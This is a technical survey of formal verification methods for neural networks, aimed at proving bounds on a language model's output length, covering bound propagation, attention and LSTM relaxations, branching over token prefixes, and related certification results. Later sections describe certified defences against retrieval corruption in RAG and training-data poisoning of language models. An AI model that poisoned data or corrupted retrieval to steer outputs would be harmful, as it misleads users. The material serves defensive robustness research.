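The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, is a good guide to what existing tools can attempt. The largest network listed in both *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The properties to be verified involve changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. VGGNet16 computes its answer in a single pass, without feeding generated tokens back in as a language model does.

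The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters, but they have only two inputs and many of their weights are zero. An image-generation benchmark, which includes transformers, has networks with up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary.

The transformers that must withstand changes to a whole image are far smaller, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. They were deliberately reduced to two or three layers, with three attention heads each, and their usual normalization was replaced with a kind that is easier to verify. They classify only about 60 percent of unaltered test images correctly. Each pixel may change by up to 1/255 of its range, and the verifier has 100 seconds per image. A language model such as Qwen3-8B has about 100,000 times as many parameters, and proving a bound of 200 tokens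 would mean covering 201 passes through it.

Neither year's overview of benchmark networks lists a recurrent one, although the 2026 overview omits several new tasks. Some of the tools, including α,β-CROWN, which won in both years, are described as supporting recurrent networks and transformers. Proving a property of a decoder that chooses tokens takes much more than supporting its architecture, and the listed benchmarks do not test this.

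The benchmark closest to language is safeNLP, whose 1,080 cases concern sentences that a chatbot might receive. A language model first turns each sentence into a vector, and the benchmark reduces that vector to 30 numbers. The verifier then checks a separate classifier with about 4,000 parameters on a box of these reduced vectors, so the proof does not cover the language model.

Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express a property that involves several applications of the same network, so entering a length specification would have required combining all the steps into one large network. Version 2.0 allows several networks and nonlinear operations, which makes notation less of an obstacle. Verifiers also have trouble with choices, as another benchmark shows. Its original application used one network's output to select which network to run next, much as a decoder uses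 its output to select the next embedding. The proposers found this step inconvenient or impossible for the verifiers, so they trained a single larger network to replace the whole arrangement.

Complete verification takes a lot of computation even for ordinary classifiers. A 2026 benchmark draws on 60,000 tests of six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each test and timed out on 2,994. The timeout rate was highest, at 14.33 percent, for a network trained to resist pixel changes of 2/255. For a network of the same design trained to resist changes of 8/255, the rate was only 1.32 percent, but accuracy on unaltered images was 57.74 percent, compared with 85.37 percent for the first network. This suggests that training can make a network easier to verify but considerably less accurate, though the two networks were also tested against pixel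 changes of different sizes.

α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programs for smaller networks. For larger ones, it uses bound propagation, which computes limits layer by layer, and splits the problem into cases when those limits are too loose to decide it.

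## Bounding one decoding step in larger models

For larger networks, verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can compute an upper bound on the continuation margin over the whole domain instead of its exact maximum. If this bound is negative at some decoding step, EOS outscores every other token at that step for every input in the domain, so the output ends there at the latest. Even a loose bound can prove this. For example, if the true maximum is −2, a bound of −0.1 is enough. If the bound is positive, the result is "unknown".

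The verifier handles the margin one token at a time. For each token z other than EOS, it computes an upper bound on the difference

o[z] − o[EOS]

and the largest of these bounds is an upper bound on the margin. A robustness proof for a classifier has the same form, because the correct label must outscore each of the others on every permitted input. Proving that a decoder stops at a given step amounts to proving that a classifier always answers EOS.

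Methods developed for classifiers therefore apply in principle to a decoding step. Researchers have used the methods described here to certify classifiers and single attention heads, but not to bound output length. A decoder also has far more differences to bound. A classifier of ten digits has nine, whereas the 2019 translation model would have 36,547 if its output vocabulary is as large as its input vocabulary.

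At the first decoding step, only the input varies. At later steps, the bound must also cover every token sequence the decoder may have picked by then, which is a separate difficulty. If we hold the earlier tokens fixed, the calculation is the same at every step.

### Linear bounds on one ReLU

To keep track of how units depend on each other, which interval arithmetic does not do, CROWN (short for Convex Relaxation based Optimization for Worst-case Neurons) and its descendants use linear functions as limits instead of fixed numbers. If the input p of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

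αp ≤ ReLU(p) ≤ u(p − l) / (u − l)

The upper line also appears in the relaxation of the mixed-integer program. The lower line may have any slope α from 0 to 1.

A toy decoding step shows how this works. Its input x lies between −1 and 2, it has one ReLU, h = ReLU(x), and its three logits are

o[a] = h

o[b] = 1 + x − h

o[EOS] = 1.2 + 0.5x

For token a, the difference to bound is h − 0.5x − 1.2. Since h has a positive coefficient, the verifier replaces it with its upper line, (2/3)(x + 1), which gives x/6 − 0.533. This is largest at x = 2, where it equals −0.2, so o[a] is always below o[EOS]. Bounding each logit separately would not have shown this, because the separate intervals allow o[a] to be 2 while o[EOS] is 0.7, although these values occur at opposite ends of the domain.

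For token b, the difference is −0.2 + 0.5x − h. Because h has a negative coefficient, the verifier replaces it with its lower line, αx. The bound is then the largest value of −0.2 + (0.5 − α)x, which depends on the slope α.

| Calculation | Bound for token a | Bound for token b |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals for the logits | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
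| Linear bounds, α = 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| True maximum | −0.2 | −0.2 |

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes the usual rule for choosing the slope. The rule sets α to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 if u is smaller, which minimizes the area between the two lines. In the example, u is 2 and −l is 1, so the rule sets α to 1 and the verdict is "unknown". With any slope between 0.4 and 0.7, the bound would have proved that the model stops. The variant α-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to improve the final bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 is sound, so the search can stop at any point without risking a false proof.

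In a deep network, the verifier starts from the difference between two logits and works backward. It replaces each unit with its upper or lower bounding line, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient, and collects terms before moving to the previous layer. It inserts the limits of the input pixels only once the expression contains no other variables. This procedure, called back-substitution, lets terms for the same pixel cancel, which interval arithmetic does not.

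For the two-number state that rotates around (10, 10), interval arithmetic widened the limits by a factor of 1.4 at every step. Back-substitution keeps them within 0.142 of 10 for any number of steps, because it shows that the inputs to both ReLUs stay near 10, where the ReLUs are exactly linear. Linear bounds lose accuracy only where a ReLU is unstable or another function is nonlinear.

### Planes for the gates of a recurrent network

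The recurrent networks in the captioning and translation models are not linear anywhere. At each step, an LSTM unit updates a memory v and an output h:

vₜ = σ(f) · vₜ₋₁ + σ(i) · tanh(g)

hₜ = σ(r) · tanh(vₜ)

Here f, i, g and r are linear functions of the new input and the previous outputs, σ is the sigmoid, and tanh is a similar S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Each product depends on two varying numbers, so its graph is a curved surface. Its linear bounds are planes, and no formula gives the best ones.

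Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a verifier called PROVER that computes these planes. To find a lower plane for σ(x) · tanh(y), it picks 100 random points in the rectangle of possible x and y values. A linear program with three unknowns then fits a plane as closely as possible under the surface at those points. The plane may still rise above the surface between the points, so PROVER calculates the largest violation, which must occur at a corner of the rectangle or where certain derivatives are zero, and lowers the plane by that amount. Lowering the plane makes it sound, so the sampling affects only how tight it is.

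The plane that fits a surface most closely may not give the best final bound, for the same reason that the area rule gave a poor slope in the toy example. PROVER computes five candidate planes for each bound by sampling from the whole rectangle and from the four triangles that its diagonals cut off. A weighted average of valid planes is also valid if the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the verifier can tune the weights by gradient descent. In an example with a single LSTM cell, the closest-fitting planes give a lower bound of −0.11 on the correct output's lead. The tuned planes raise this bound to 0.01, which proves that the correct output always scores highest.

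Ryou and colleagues tested LSTMs that read a handwritten digit as a sequence of slices, then classify it. The table gives the share of 100 correctly classified images that PROVER certified when every pixel could change by 0.01.

| Slices | Layers | Units per layer | One plane | Tuned planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 32 | 89% | 91% |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | 73% | 92% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 65% | 95% |
| 4 | 1 | 128 | 95% | 95% |
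| 7 | 1 | 32 | 56% | 63% |

With one plane, adding layers lowers the certified share, but with tuned planes the share rises slightly, from 91 percent with one layer to 95 percent with three. Tuning helps much less when slices are added, and the certified share falls from 91 percent with four slices to 63 percent with seven. Ryou and colleagues attribute this drop to errors that accumulate from one slice to the next. A recurrent decoder would accumulate errors in the same way because it runs the network once for every token.

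The largest network PROVER verified has four layers of 256 units and recognizes six kinds of human activity from motion sensors. PROVER was also applied to a speech model with two layers of 50 units, which chooses among 35 words and is right about 80 percent of the time. It certified 46 percent of the correctly classified recordings against changes 100 decibels quieter than the recording. Such a change is at most one hundred-thousandth of the recording's peak, less than one step of ordinary 16-bit audio. On a smaller model for spoken digits, PROVER could certify recordings against changes at −70 decibels, or about 0.03 percent of the peak. At that level, the tuned planes certified twice as many recordings as single planes.

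The number of labels strongly affects the running time, because PROVER tunes the planes again for each wrong label. The motion-sensor network took less time than the much smaller speech networks because it has only five wrong labels. Repeating the whole search for each of tens of thousands of wrong tokens would be impractical, so a verifier for a decoder would first have to rule out most tokens with bounds that take less computation.

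All these networks read an entire sequence and then give one answer. They never feed a chosen token back into the next step.

### The product of queries and keys

An attention score in a transformer is a sum of products qk, where q is a number from the query, k is a number from the key, and both depend on the input.

Over a rectangle of possible values for q and k, the product qk forms a saddle. Two planes lie above it and touch it along two edges each:

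qk ≤ k_max · q + q_min · k − q_min · k_max

qk ≤ k_min · q + q_max · k − q_max · k_min

If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, the planes that bound their product from above are 1 + q − k and 1 − q + k. At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The second plane gives exactly −1, but the first gives 3. At q = −1 and k = 1, the planes' values are swapped. At q = k = 0, the product is 0, but both planes give 1. A single score may add up dozens of such products, along with their errors.

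An earlier transformer verifier, by Shi and colleagues, always used the first plane. Liu and colleagues combine the two. At each point the lower of the two planes, U₁ and U₂, is the better bound, and they write it as

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂)

This isn't linear, but only because it contains a ReLU, which verifiers already bound from below with a line of slope α. Substituting that line gives the plane (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂. Verifiers can then look for good planes in attention by searching over α, as they do for slopes in ReLU networks.

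Their method, BuFFeT, has a fast version that chooses α by the area rule and a slow one that optimizes all the slopes together. The published formula for the fast version computes the limits of U₁ − U₂ from the separate ranges of q and k. These limits are always −w and w, where w is the product of the two ranges' widths, so the two areas are always equal and the rule doesn't favor either plane. The gains that Liu and colleagues report for this version presumably come from tighter limits in their code or from how it breaks ties.

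The experiments used ten models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Eight had between one and six layers, each 512 numbers wide, with a simplified form of normalization, and the other two were copies of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. The experiments compared the largest distance that each method could certify the embedding of one word can move without changing the label. With one layer, BuFFeT did about as well as the earlier method. The slow version certified distances up to 3.6 times as large with six layers and up to about 2.7 times as large with TinyBERT, but it took 33.5 to 96.9 times as long. On one of the six-layer models, the average time rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes.

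These ratios are the best cases. In a smaller test on a three-layer model at a fixed distance, the slow version improved the bound on the winning label's lead by only 0.46 percent on average. A tighter softmax bound from other researchers improved it by 1.18 percent, and using both improved it by 1.61 percent. Better planes for the products therefore help mainly in deeper models, where errors have more layers to grow through.

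The domain also differs from the one in a length specification for text. A small region around a word's embedding may contain no other word, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. To cover real substitutions, the region must include the embeddings of the substitutes, which widens the ranges of q and k and loosens the planes.

### The softmax inside attention

The weights that softmax computes from the scores depend on each other, because raising one score lowers all the other weights.

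Suppose a verifier has a separate interval for each of n scores and needs the largest possible average of n fixed numbers, weighted according to those scores. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves this problem exactly. Raising a position's score pulls the average toward that position's number, so the average is largest when positions with numbers above it have their highest permitted scores and positions with numbers below it have their lowest. The largest average isn't known in advance, so the method sorts the numbers from largest to smallest and tries every cutoff, with scores before the cutoff at their upper limits and the rest at their lower limits. That leaves n + 1 candidates instead of 2ⁿ, and a computer can check them all almost as fast as it can sort the list.

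For example, take three positions with the numbers 6, 3 and 0, and scores between 0 and 0.69, so that each exponential lies between 1 and 2. The four candidates are

- no scores raised: (6 + 3 + 0) / 3 = 3
- the first raised: (12 + 3 + 0) / 4 = 3.75
- the first two raised: (12 + 6 + 0) / 5 = 3.6
- all three raised: (12 + 6 + 0) / 6 = 3

The maximum is 3.75. If the weights were bounded separately, each could lie between 0.2 and 0.5, and the average could reach 3.9 even if the weights had to add up to 1.

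Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi added this calculation to a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small models with one attention layer. One model distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones and divides each picture into 16 patches, which serve as tokens. When each pixel could change by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of certified pictures rose from 20.3 to 77.8 percent, counting only pictures that the model classifies correctly when unaltered.

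Other settings gave smaller gains. With all ten digits, the certified share at the same radius rose from 0.1 to 1.2 percent. On pictures of clothing, a model that also had a feed-forward layer after attention had its certified share rise from 5.6 to 14 percent of all test pictures at a radius of 0.02.

Another test used synthetic attention problems at a radius of 0.02, with 600 trials for each number of tokens. The method certified 18 percent of the trials with 4 tokens, 5.3 percent with 8, 0.7 percent with 16, and none with 32, 64 or 128. The average lead after the strongest attack was still slightly positive at every size, so some of the failures were due to loose bounds rather than false claims.

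A 49-token version of a trained model that separates zeros from ones reached 92.5 percent at a radius of 0.03, so the synthetic test's result of zero at 32 tokens is not a general limit. The synthetic test used crude score intervals, based on separate ranges for queries and keys, and its random problems have smaller leads than the trained model. The test still shows that a verifier can handle softmax perfectly and prove nothing if the score intervals are wide.

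A general search, using a version of α,β-CROWN that splits the domain, certified 12 of 24 very small synthetic cases with four tokens, with a limit of 600 seconds per case. The new method certified 15 of the 24 and took about 0.03 seconds per case.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no sound method can get a tighter bound from the score intervals alone. The remaining error comes from treating scores and values as independent. If a change to a token raises its score but lowers its value, the calculation still combines the highest score with the highest value, even though no input produces both.

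### The exact worst case of one attention head

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies how hard it is to find the true maximum when scores and values change together. It considers one attention head, a single copy of the attention calculation with its own weights. The query comes from the position whose output the head computes, and the keys and values come from the positions that position attends to.

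If the query can't change, the worst case is easy to compute. Write sⱼ for the score of position j and vⱼ for the number it contributes to the quantity of interest. The head's output exceeds a given number λ exactly when

Σⱼ e^(sⱼ) · (vⱼ − λ) > 0

Each term depends on a single token, so a program can maximize the terms one at a time. If the sum of these maxima is positive, some permitted input gives an output above λ, and if it is negative, none does. Repeating the test for different values of λ narrows down the maximum output to any desired accuracy.

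The method also works when the query changes, provided that each token comes from an explicit list. The program tries every candidate for the query and solves the easier, fixed-query problem for each one. With 20 positions and 50 substitutes for each, about 1.4 × 10³⁴ texts are possible, but the program computes only about 50,000 scores. It can also limit the number of replaced tokens by keeping only the replacements that raise the sum most. In the first layer of a language model, this could give a head's exact worst case over a realistic set of texts. From the second layer on, every position contains information from several tokens, so it no longer has its own short list of possible values.

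The problem becomes NP-hard when the query and a key both vary over boxes, even with only two tokens. Ataei proves this using the maximum cut problem, the task of dividing a graph's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. He constructs a head in which each coordinate of the two tokens represents a choice between the groups, and the score is highest for the best division. Two tokens are enough because the difficulty grows with the number of coordinates in each token. The head's values are constant, so the hardness comes entirely from the product of query and key.

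Approximation is also hard in some cases. Ataei considers heads of this kind whose score range is between 1.12 and 2 units wide. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a bound within half a percent of the output's range for all of them. Tight bounds may still be possible for the heads of a particular trained model. The result applies to boxes, and the difficulty for other shapes is partly open.

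### Tighter bounds for single heads of GPT-2

Ataei's own bound handles the whole head in one optimization problem. The problem has extra variables for products, such as a query change times a key change or an attention weight times the change in the token it applies to. A matrix of these variables must be positive semidefinite, as it always is for genuine products. This constraint links the scores to the values, which separate intervals can't do. For the exponential in softmax, the problem uses the exact curve as the lower limit and a straight line as the upper limit.

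For small changes, the error of this bound shrinks roughly with the square of the radius. If a bound uses separate ranges for scores and values, its error shrinks only in proportion to the radius. The change in the output shrinks at the same rate, so such a bound stays just as loose relative to that change, however small the radius is.

Ataei also explains part of the looseness of CROWN, which bounds one operation at a time. Suppose the 768 numbers that represent a token in GPT-2 small may change by any amounts whose squares add up to at most ρ². A verifier that bounds each square separately has to allow ρ² for each one, so its bound on the sum is 768ρ² instead of ρ². Better slopes cannot remove this error, because each square is still bounded as if it could account for all of ρ². A similar sum appears in the normalization step of a transformer, where the bound is too large by a factor of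 767.

GPT-2 small is a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Ataei tested all 144 heads on five prompts of about 20 tokens, changing every token that the head read, including the query. His bound was tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The median gap between the bound and the output on the worst input he found was 0.9 percent of the output's range when the changes were at most 0.1 percent of each token's size, and 13.5 percent when they were at most 1 percent.

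The calculations are slow. The median time for one head was 22 seconds with 5 tokens to attend to, 115 seconds with 9, and 382 seconds with 13. At 382 seconds per head, covering all 144 heads once would take about 15 hours for a text of only 13 tokens.

These results describe single heads, not the whole model. Ataei applied the changes directly to each head's input, whichever layer the head was in. In a running model, the earlier layers determine which changes can reach a head in the seventh layer, so a verifier would have to bound those changes first.

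Ataei bounds a head's output along a direction that can be chosen freely. If that direction were the one that raises the logit of some token z relative to EOS, the bound would limit how much the head can directly add to o[z] − o[EOS], with the scale of the final normalization held constant. In his experiments, he measured each head along the direction of its own normal output instead. Even with the first direction, adding up the worst cases of all 144 heads would not bound the continuation margin, because a head in an early layer also changes the inputs to later heads and feed-forward layers.

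## Extending the bound over many decoding steps

A one-step bound treats the earlier tokens as known. At the first step there are none. If a verifier can prove which token the decoder picks at that step for every input in the domain, the earlier token is also known at the second step, and the verifier can continue this way until EOS.

The property to prove at each step is token stability, which means that every input in the domain makes the model choose the same token. Running the model on the reference input gives the expected tokens y₀, y₁ and so on, ending in EOS. For each of them, the verifier has to show that

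o[yₜ] − o[z] > 0 for every other token z and every x in S

where the model computes the logits from x and the fixed tokens before yₜ. This is the same kind of calculation as for EOS, with the expected token in its place. If it succeeds for every token up to and including EOS, all inputs in S give the same output. They then have the same length too, and the specification holds for any K no smaller than that length.

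In the one-number model at radius 0.2, the token "a" scores higher than EOS at the first two steps for every input, and EOS scores higher at the third. The output is therefore always "a a", and three comparisons establish this without the solver's search.

Fixing the tokens removes the jumps from one embedding to another. In a recurrent decoder, errors in the bounds on the state can still accumulate from step to step. In a transformer, the fixed tokens enter as constants, and the input passes through the same number of layers at every step, although later steps have more positions to attend to.

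### Proofs for models that read words

*STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) certifies models that read a word from a photograph, such as the text on a number plate. One of these models has an LSTM decoder that receives its previous character at each step and ends the word with an end token. The models already have a preset maximum number of characters, but a certificate guarantees that no permitted change to the pixels alters the word, so the end token always comes at the same place and the length stays the same.

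The table shows what share of the correctly read pictures Shao and colleagues certified, as a range over six datasets of 200 pictures each. The transformer in the last column predicts all the characters at once, without feeding any of them back.

| Largest change per pixel | LSTM decoder | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 88–95% | 95.5–98.5% |
| 0.003 | 35–82% | 58.5–87% |
| 0.005 | 11–52% | 41–74.5% |

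For the LSTM decoder, the certified share fell sharply for words longer than 9 characters, and the verifier had trouble with words of 11 or more. The transformer's share fell less, because a longer word does not make its calculation deeper. This is encouraging for transformers in general, but the result does not carry over directly to language models, because they feed their output tokens back in as input.

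The models had only 500,000 to 700,000 parameters, and the researchers had trained them to resist small changes. Existing pre-trained transformers for the same task were too large to include. The LSTM decoder took an average of 92 seconds per picture, and the transformer took 14 seconds.

### When several tokens remain possible

Token stability is a stronger property than a length bound requires, because a caption can change from "a dog on the grass" to "a cat on the grass" without getting longer. Stability also becomes harder to prove as outputs grow. If a verifier had an independent 99 percent chance of succeeding at each step, it would certify only about 13 percent of 200-token outputs.

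The alternative is to follow every output that might occur. The procedure below is derived from the definitions of greedy decoding and output length and is not a published tool.

1. Start a list that contains only the empty prefix, the output before any token.
2. For each prefix on the list, fix its tokens and bound the differences between the logits over all of S.
3. Discard every token that some other token outscores on all of S.
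4. For each remaining token other than EOS, add it to the prefix and put the result on the list for the next step. If only EOS remains, the branch closes.
5. Repeat this for K + 1 steps. If every branch has closed by then, the bound is proved.

The procedure is sound because each input's real output stays on the list until it ends. The decoder picks a token with the highest logit, and step 3 never discards such a token, since no other token has a higher logit on that input. An empty list therefore means that the output for every input in S has reached EOS.

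In the one-number model at radius 0.4, the specification with K = 3 is true, but the third token is not stable. The first two tokens are still always a. The third state lies between 0 and 0.6, so both a and EOS remain possible. EOS would end the output, so only the prefix "a a a" is left to check. After this prefix the state is 0 for every input, so only EOS is possible and the last branch closes at the fourth step. This proves the bound in a case where the mixed-integer program had an optimum of exactly zero.

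A surviving prefix of K + 1 tokens may belong to a real counterexample, or it may have survived only because the bounds were loose, so it does not refute the specification. A gradient search can still use the prefix as a target and look for an input that produces those tokens.

A verifier can also keep impossible prefixes if it considers all of S again at each step, including inputs that could not have produced the earlier tokens. Suppose the one-number model has a third token, b, which outscores a when the state is above 2.3 and leaves the state unchanged. For inputs from 2.0 to 2.4, the first token can be a or b. After b, the verifier still finds a state between 2.0 and 2.4, so it keeps both tokens and adds the prefix "b a". No input produces this prefix, because only inputs above 2.3 lead to b, and they lead to b again.

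To rule out such prefixes, the verifier must store the condition for each choice with the prefix. Here the condition is that x is at least 2.3. In a larger model, the verifier can use a linear upper bound on the chosen token's lead over each rival and require that bound to be at least zero. A mixed-integer solver enforces the exact conditions when it branches on the greedy choices, but this takes far more computation.

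### The number of branches

If two tokens remain possible at every step, the number of branches doubles each time, reaching 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 after 20 steps. At one second per branch, bounding the next step for all of them would take about 12 days. If only 5 of the 20 steps have two possible tokens, there are at most 32 branches. The procedure is therefore practical only when most steps have a single possible token.

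Loose bounds make this worse, because each token they fail to rule out, even though no input produces it, starts another branch. Such a branch may never end, since a prefix that no input produces can put the decoder in a state where it repeats itself. A single endless branch is enough to prevent the proof.

With a recurrent decoder, the verifier can merge some prefixes, because the past affects later steps only through the state. With the token b above, the prefixes "a b" and "b a" both lower the state by 1, so the verifier can treat them as one case. When two prefixes lead to slightly different sets of states, it can use a set that covers both, but the bounds become looser. A transformer keeps the whole prefix in its context, so merging two prefixes would require bounding the network over more than one possible token at an earlier position.

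Branching is much easier when tokens are not fed back into the network. A third model that Shao and colleagues tested assigns a label to each of T vertical slices of the picture, then removes repeated labels and blanks to get the word. Their verifier lists the possible labels for each slice, stops without a proof if any slice has more than three, and otherwise checks every combination. There can be up to 3ᵀ combinations, but in practice there were at most a few dozen. The labels don't affect each other's logits, so the verifier can use the same bounds on the network for every combination.

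### Splitting the input domain

Another option is to divide S into parts and verify each separately. If the bound holds on every part, it holds on all of S. Smaller parts give tighter bounds, and a ReLU that is unstable over all of S may be stable on each part.

In the one-number model at radius 0.4, every input from 1.8 to 2.45 gives "a a", and token stability proves it. From 2.55 to 2.6, the third token is always a, so every input in that part is a counterexample to K = 2. At x = 2.5, a and EOS tie. The part of the domain that contains 2.5 has two possible tokens however small it is, so splitting alone cannot establish token stability there. A verifier can still prove K = 3 for that part by following both branches.

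Splitting a domain reduces the work when the tighter bounds discard further tokens at later steps or rule out prefixes that no input produces. Separating two branches does not reduce it by itself, because two parts with one output each require about as many calculations as one domain with two outputs.

Splitting the input set works best when a few input values determine which token scores highest in close cases. Halving the range of every pixel in a digit picture would create 2³¹³⁶ parts. For text, a natural split is to fix the token at one position, which gives one part for each permitted token. Doing this at every position amounts to testing every input.

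### A decoding rule that limits the branches

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) uses a version of the branching tree for a different problem. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers a question using passages from a search, and an attacker may have replaced some of them. The paper's system, RobustRAG, runs the model separately on each passage and adds up the probabilities of each possible next token. If the top token leads the second by more than a threshold η, the system picks it. Otherwise, it picks the token the model would choose without any passages.

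A probability lies between 0 and 1, so replacing k′ passages can change the lead between two tokens by at most k′. If the lead among the untouched passages exceeds η + k′, the system is certain to output the leading token. For smaller leads, the attacker may be able to switch the system between two tokens, and the procedure follows both as separate branches. If the attacker could force any token, the procedure fails. A branch ends at EOS or at a preset limit on the number of tokens.

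The decoding rule never leaves more than two candidates, and the proof needs no bounds on values inside the network. The tree of possible responses can still grow large, with more than 1,000 for some questions. In a small part of the experiments, the researchers evaluated only a random 100 of them, which gives an estimate instead of a proof.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* uses the tree to find the worst possible answer quality. The same tree would prove a length bound if every branch ended in EOS before reaching the limit.

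*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) and *BEAVER* (2025) both assume that generation terminates instead of proving it. They describe trees that start from a single prompt and branch because the decoder samples its tokens. The first method extends each branch only up to a length chosen in advance. A lemma in the second assumes that generation ends with probability one, which a maximum length guarantees.

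Wang and colleagues are the only researchers known to have proved bounds on output length itself. A limited search of preprints up to October 2026 found no such proof for an LSTM or a transformer, although a wider search might find one. The closest results for language models prove that some or all of the output tokens cannot change.

### Text that cannot change the output

In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) study prompts made up of a fixed text, a free text and a fixed final token. They call a model "overwhelmed" if it produces the same next token for every free text up to a given length.

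The proof compares two numbers. The first, W, is an upper bound on how much any logit can differ between two permitted prompts. The second is the gap between the two highest logits on one permitted prompt. If W is less than half the gap, the next token is the same for every permitted prompt, because the highest logit can fall by at most W and any other can rise by at most W. For example, with a gap of 3 and W = 1.4, the same logit stays highest by at least 0.2. This test is simple but fairly loose, since it assumes that the prompt that lowers the highest logit the most also raises another logit the most. Bounding the difference between the two logits directly avoids this assumption.

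To compute W, Stambler and colleagues bound the share of attention that the free tokens can receive. In their experiments, W generally fell as the fixed text grew, with sharp drops at around 180 and 350 tokens.

The experiments used a single-layer transformer trained on news articles. They covered only free texts that are reorderings of one passage, either a line from *Hamlet* or a sentence from *The Old Man and the Sea*. This restricted domain is still very large, since even 20 different tokens have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. The general method also covers arbitrary free texts, but the researchers did not test it on them. They say the method extends to deeper models, but with bounds too loose to be useful.

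The researchers also let the model generate several tokens, adding each one to the fixed text and repeating the proof. For the *Hamlet* line, the guarantee held for the whole generation when the fixed text was random or a repeated phrase. It failed after a few tokens with the longer passage and with fixed text from news articles. Repeating the proof this way would prove a length bound if the guarantee held until the proved token was EOS.

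### Tokens that survive changes to the training data

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) chains proofs in the same way, but against an attacker who tampers with the training data. The prompt stays fixed, and the domain is the set of all datasets that differ from the original in at most k examples.

One method is to divide the data into separate parts and train one model on each. At every step the models vote on the next token, and all of them continue from the winning token. A changed example affects only one model, which can at worst switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, reducing the lead by two. If the lead is at least 2k + 1 votes, changing k examples cannot alter the token.

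Several tokens in a row withstand only as many changes as the token with the closest vote. Suppose 20 models vote 15 to 5 on the first token, 13 to 7 on the second, and 17 to 3 on the third. The leads are 10, 6 and 14 votes, which withstand 4, 2 and 6 changes, so the three tokens together withstand 2.

Ghitu and Wicker tested this with 20 copies each of three language models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, which they trained on human preferences between answers. With the strongest voting rule, which includes a run-off, changing one example could never alter the first token, but the part of an answer that was proved stable averaged only about 8 tokens. Against nine changes, it averaged between 0.8 and 1.3 tokens. For most chatbot answers, the stable part would end long before EOS.

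They also certified a weaker property, that tampering cannot make the model continue with a particular harmful text. Against one changed example, this guarantee held for an average of 20 to 25 tokens. The two experiments measure different things, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that proofs can cover more tokens when they don't require every token to stay the same. A length bound is also weaker than full stability.

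The method doesn't need bounds on the models' internal computations, so it works on models far larger than neural network verifiers can handle. But it slows generation, because every model has to vote on each token before the next one. In another experiment, with 500 models on a single graphics processor, the response time rose from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running the models in parallel would avoid the delay but would require much more hardware.

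### Replacing the tree with an automaton

A tree of prefixes can keep growing with every step, but a finite automaton has a fixed number of states, connected by arrows labeled with tokens. One could build an automaton for a recurrent decoder by dividing the possible values of the decoder's state into regions and making each region a state of the automaton. An arrow labeled z runs from one region to another if the decoder can pick z at some value in the first region and move to a value in the second.

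Every real output then follows a path along the arrows, so the length of the longest path from a starting region to EOS is an upper bound on the output's length. If there are no cycles, a standard algorithm finds this path in time proportional to the size of the automaton. If a path can reach a cycle before EOS, the automaton allows outputs of any length and gives no bound.

The original one-number model, without b, shows both cases. If we divide its states at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, each a moves the state down one region, because it lowers the value by 1. The decoder picks EOS below 0.5. At radius 0.4, the highest starting value is 2.6, between 2.5 and 3.5, so the longest path has three tokens, which is the exact maximum. If we instead use a single region for everything above 0.5, picking a at 2.6 leads to 1.6, which is in the same region. This creates a cycle in the automaton, so the proof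 fails even though the model always stops.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* builds a different kind of automaton, in which every arrow has a numerical weight. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding up the results reproduces the network's output for a given string. The paper does not derive a length bound, and its automata are poorly suited to one because the method for choosing the weights generally makes nearly all of them nonzero. Almost every state therefore has arrows to every other, which creates many cycles. Asking for the longest path makes sense only after removing the arrows that greedy decoding can never follow.

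Another obstacle is that the automaton is guaranteed to match the network, exactly or within a known error, only on strings up to a chosen length. The theorem covers longer strings by assuming that their total probability is small. A length proof cannot assume this, because it has to rule out long outputs.

The construction also covers only one attention layer, and its running totals all use the query of the last position. When a decoder adds a token, the last position changes, so the totals must be recomputed. The researchers have not applied the method to a real transformer because the table of strings it requires soon becomes too large.

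## Guarantees available when no proof can be completed

The methods described so far cannot prove a length bound for a full-size language model over a useful set of inputs. A developer who still needs a guarantee can change the decoder so that it has to stop. This guarantee covers every input, but the change may make the text worse. Alternatively, the developer can leave the model as it is and bound the probability of an overlong output, either for one prompt or for prompts drawn at random.

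### Decoding rules that can run forever

Suppose a model gives EOS a probability of 1 percent at every step and the token "a" the other 99 percent. If the decoder samples from these probabilities, it will eventually pick EOS, after 99 tokens on average. Greedy decoding picks "a" every time and never stops.

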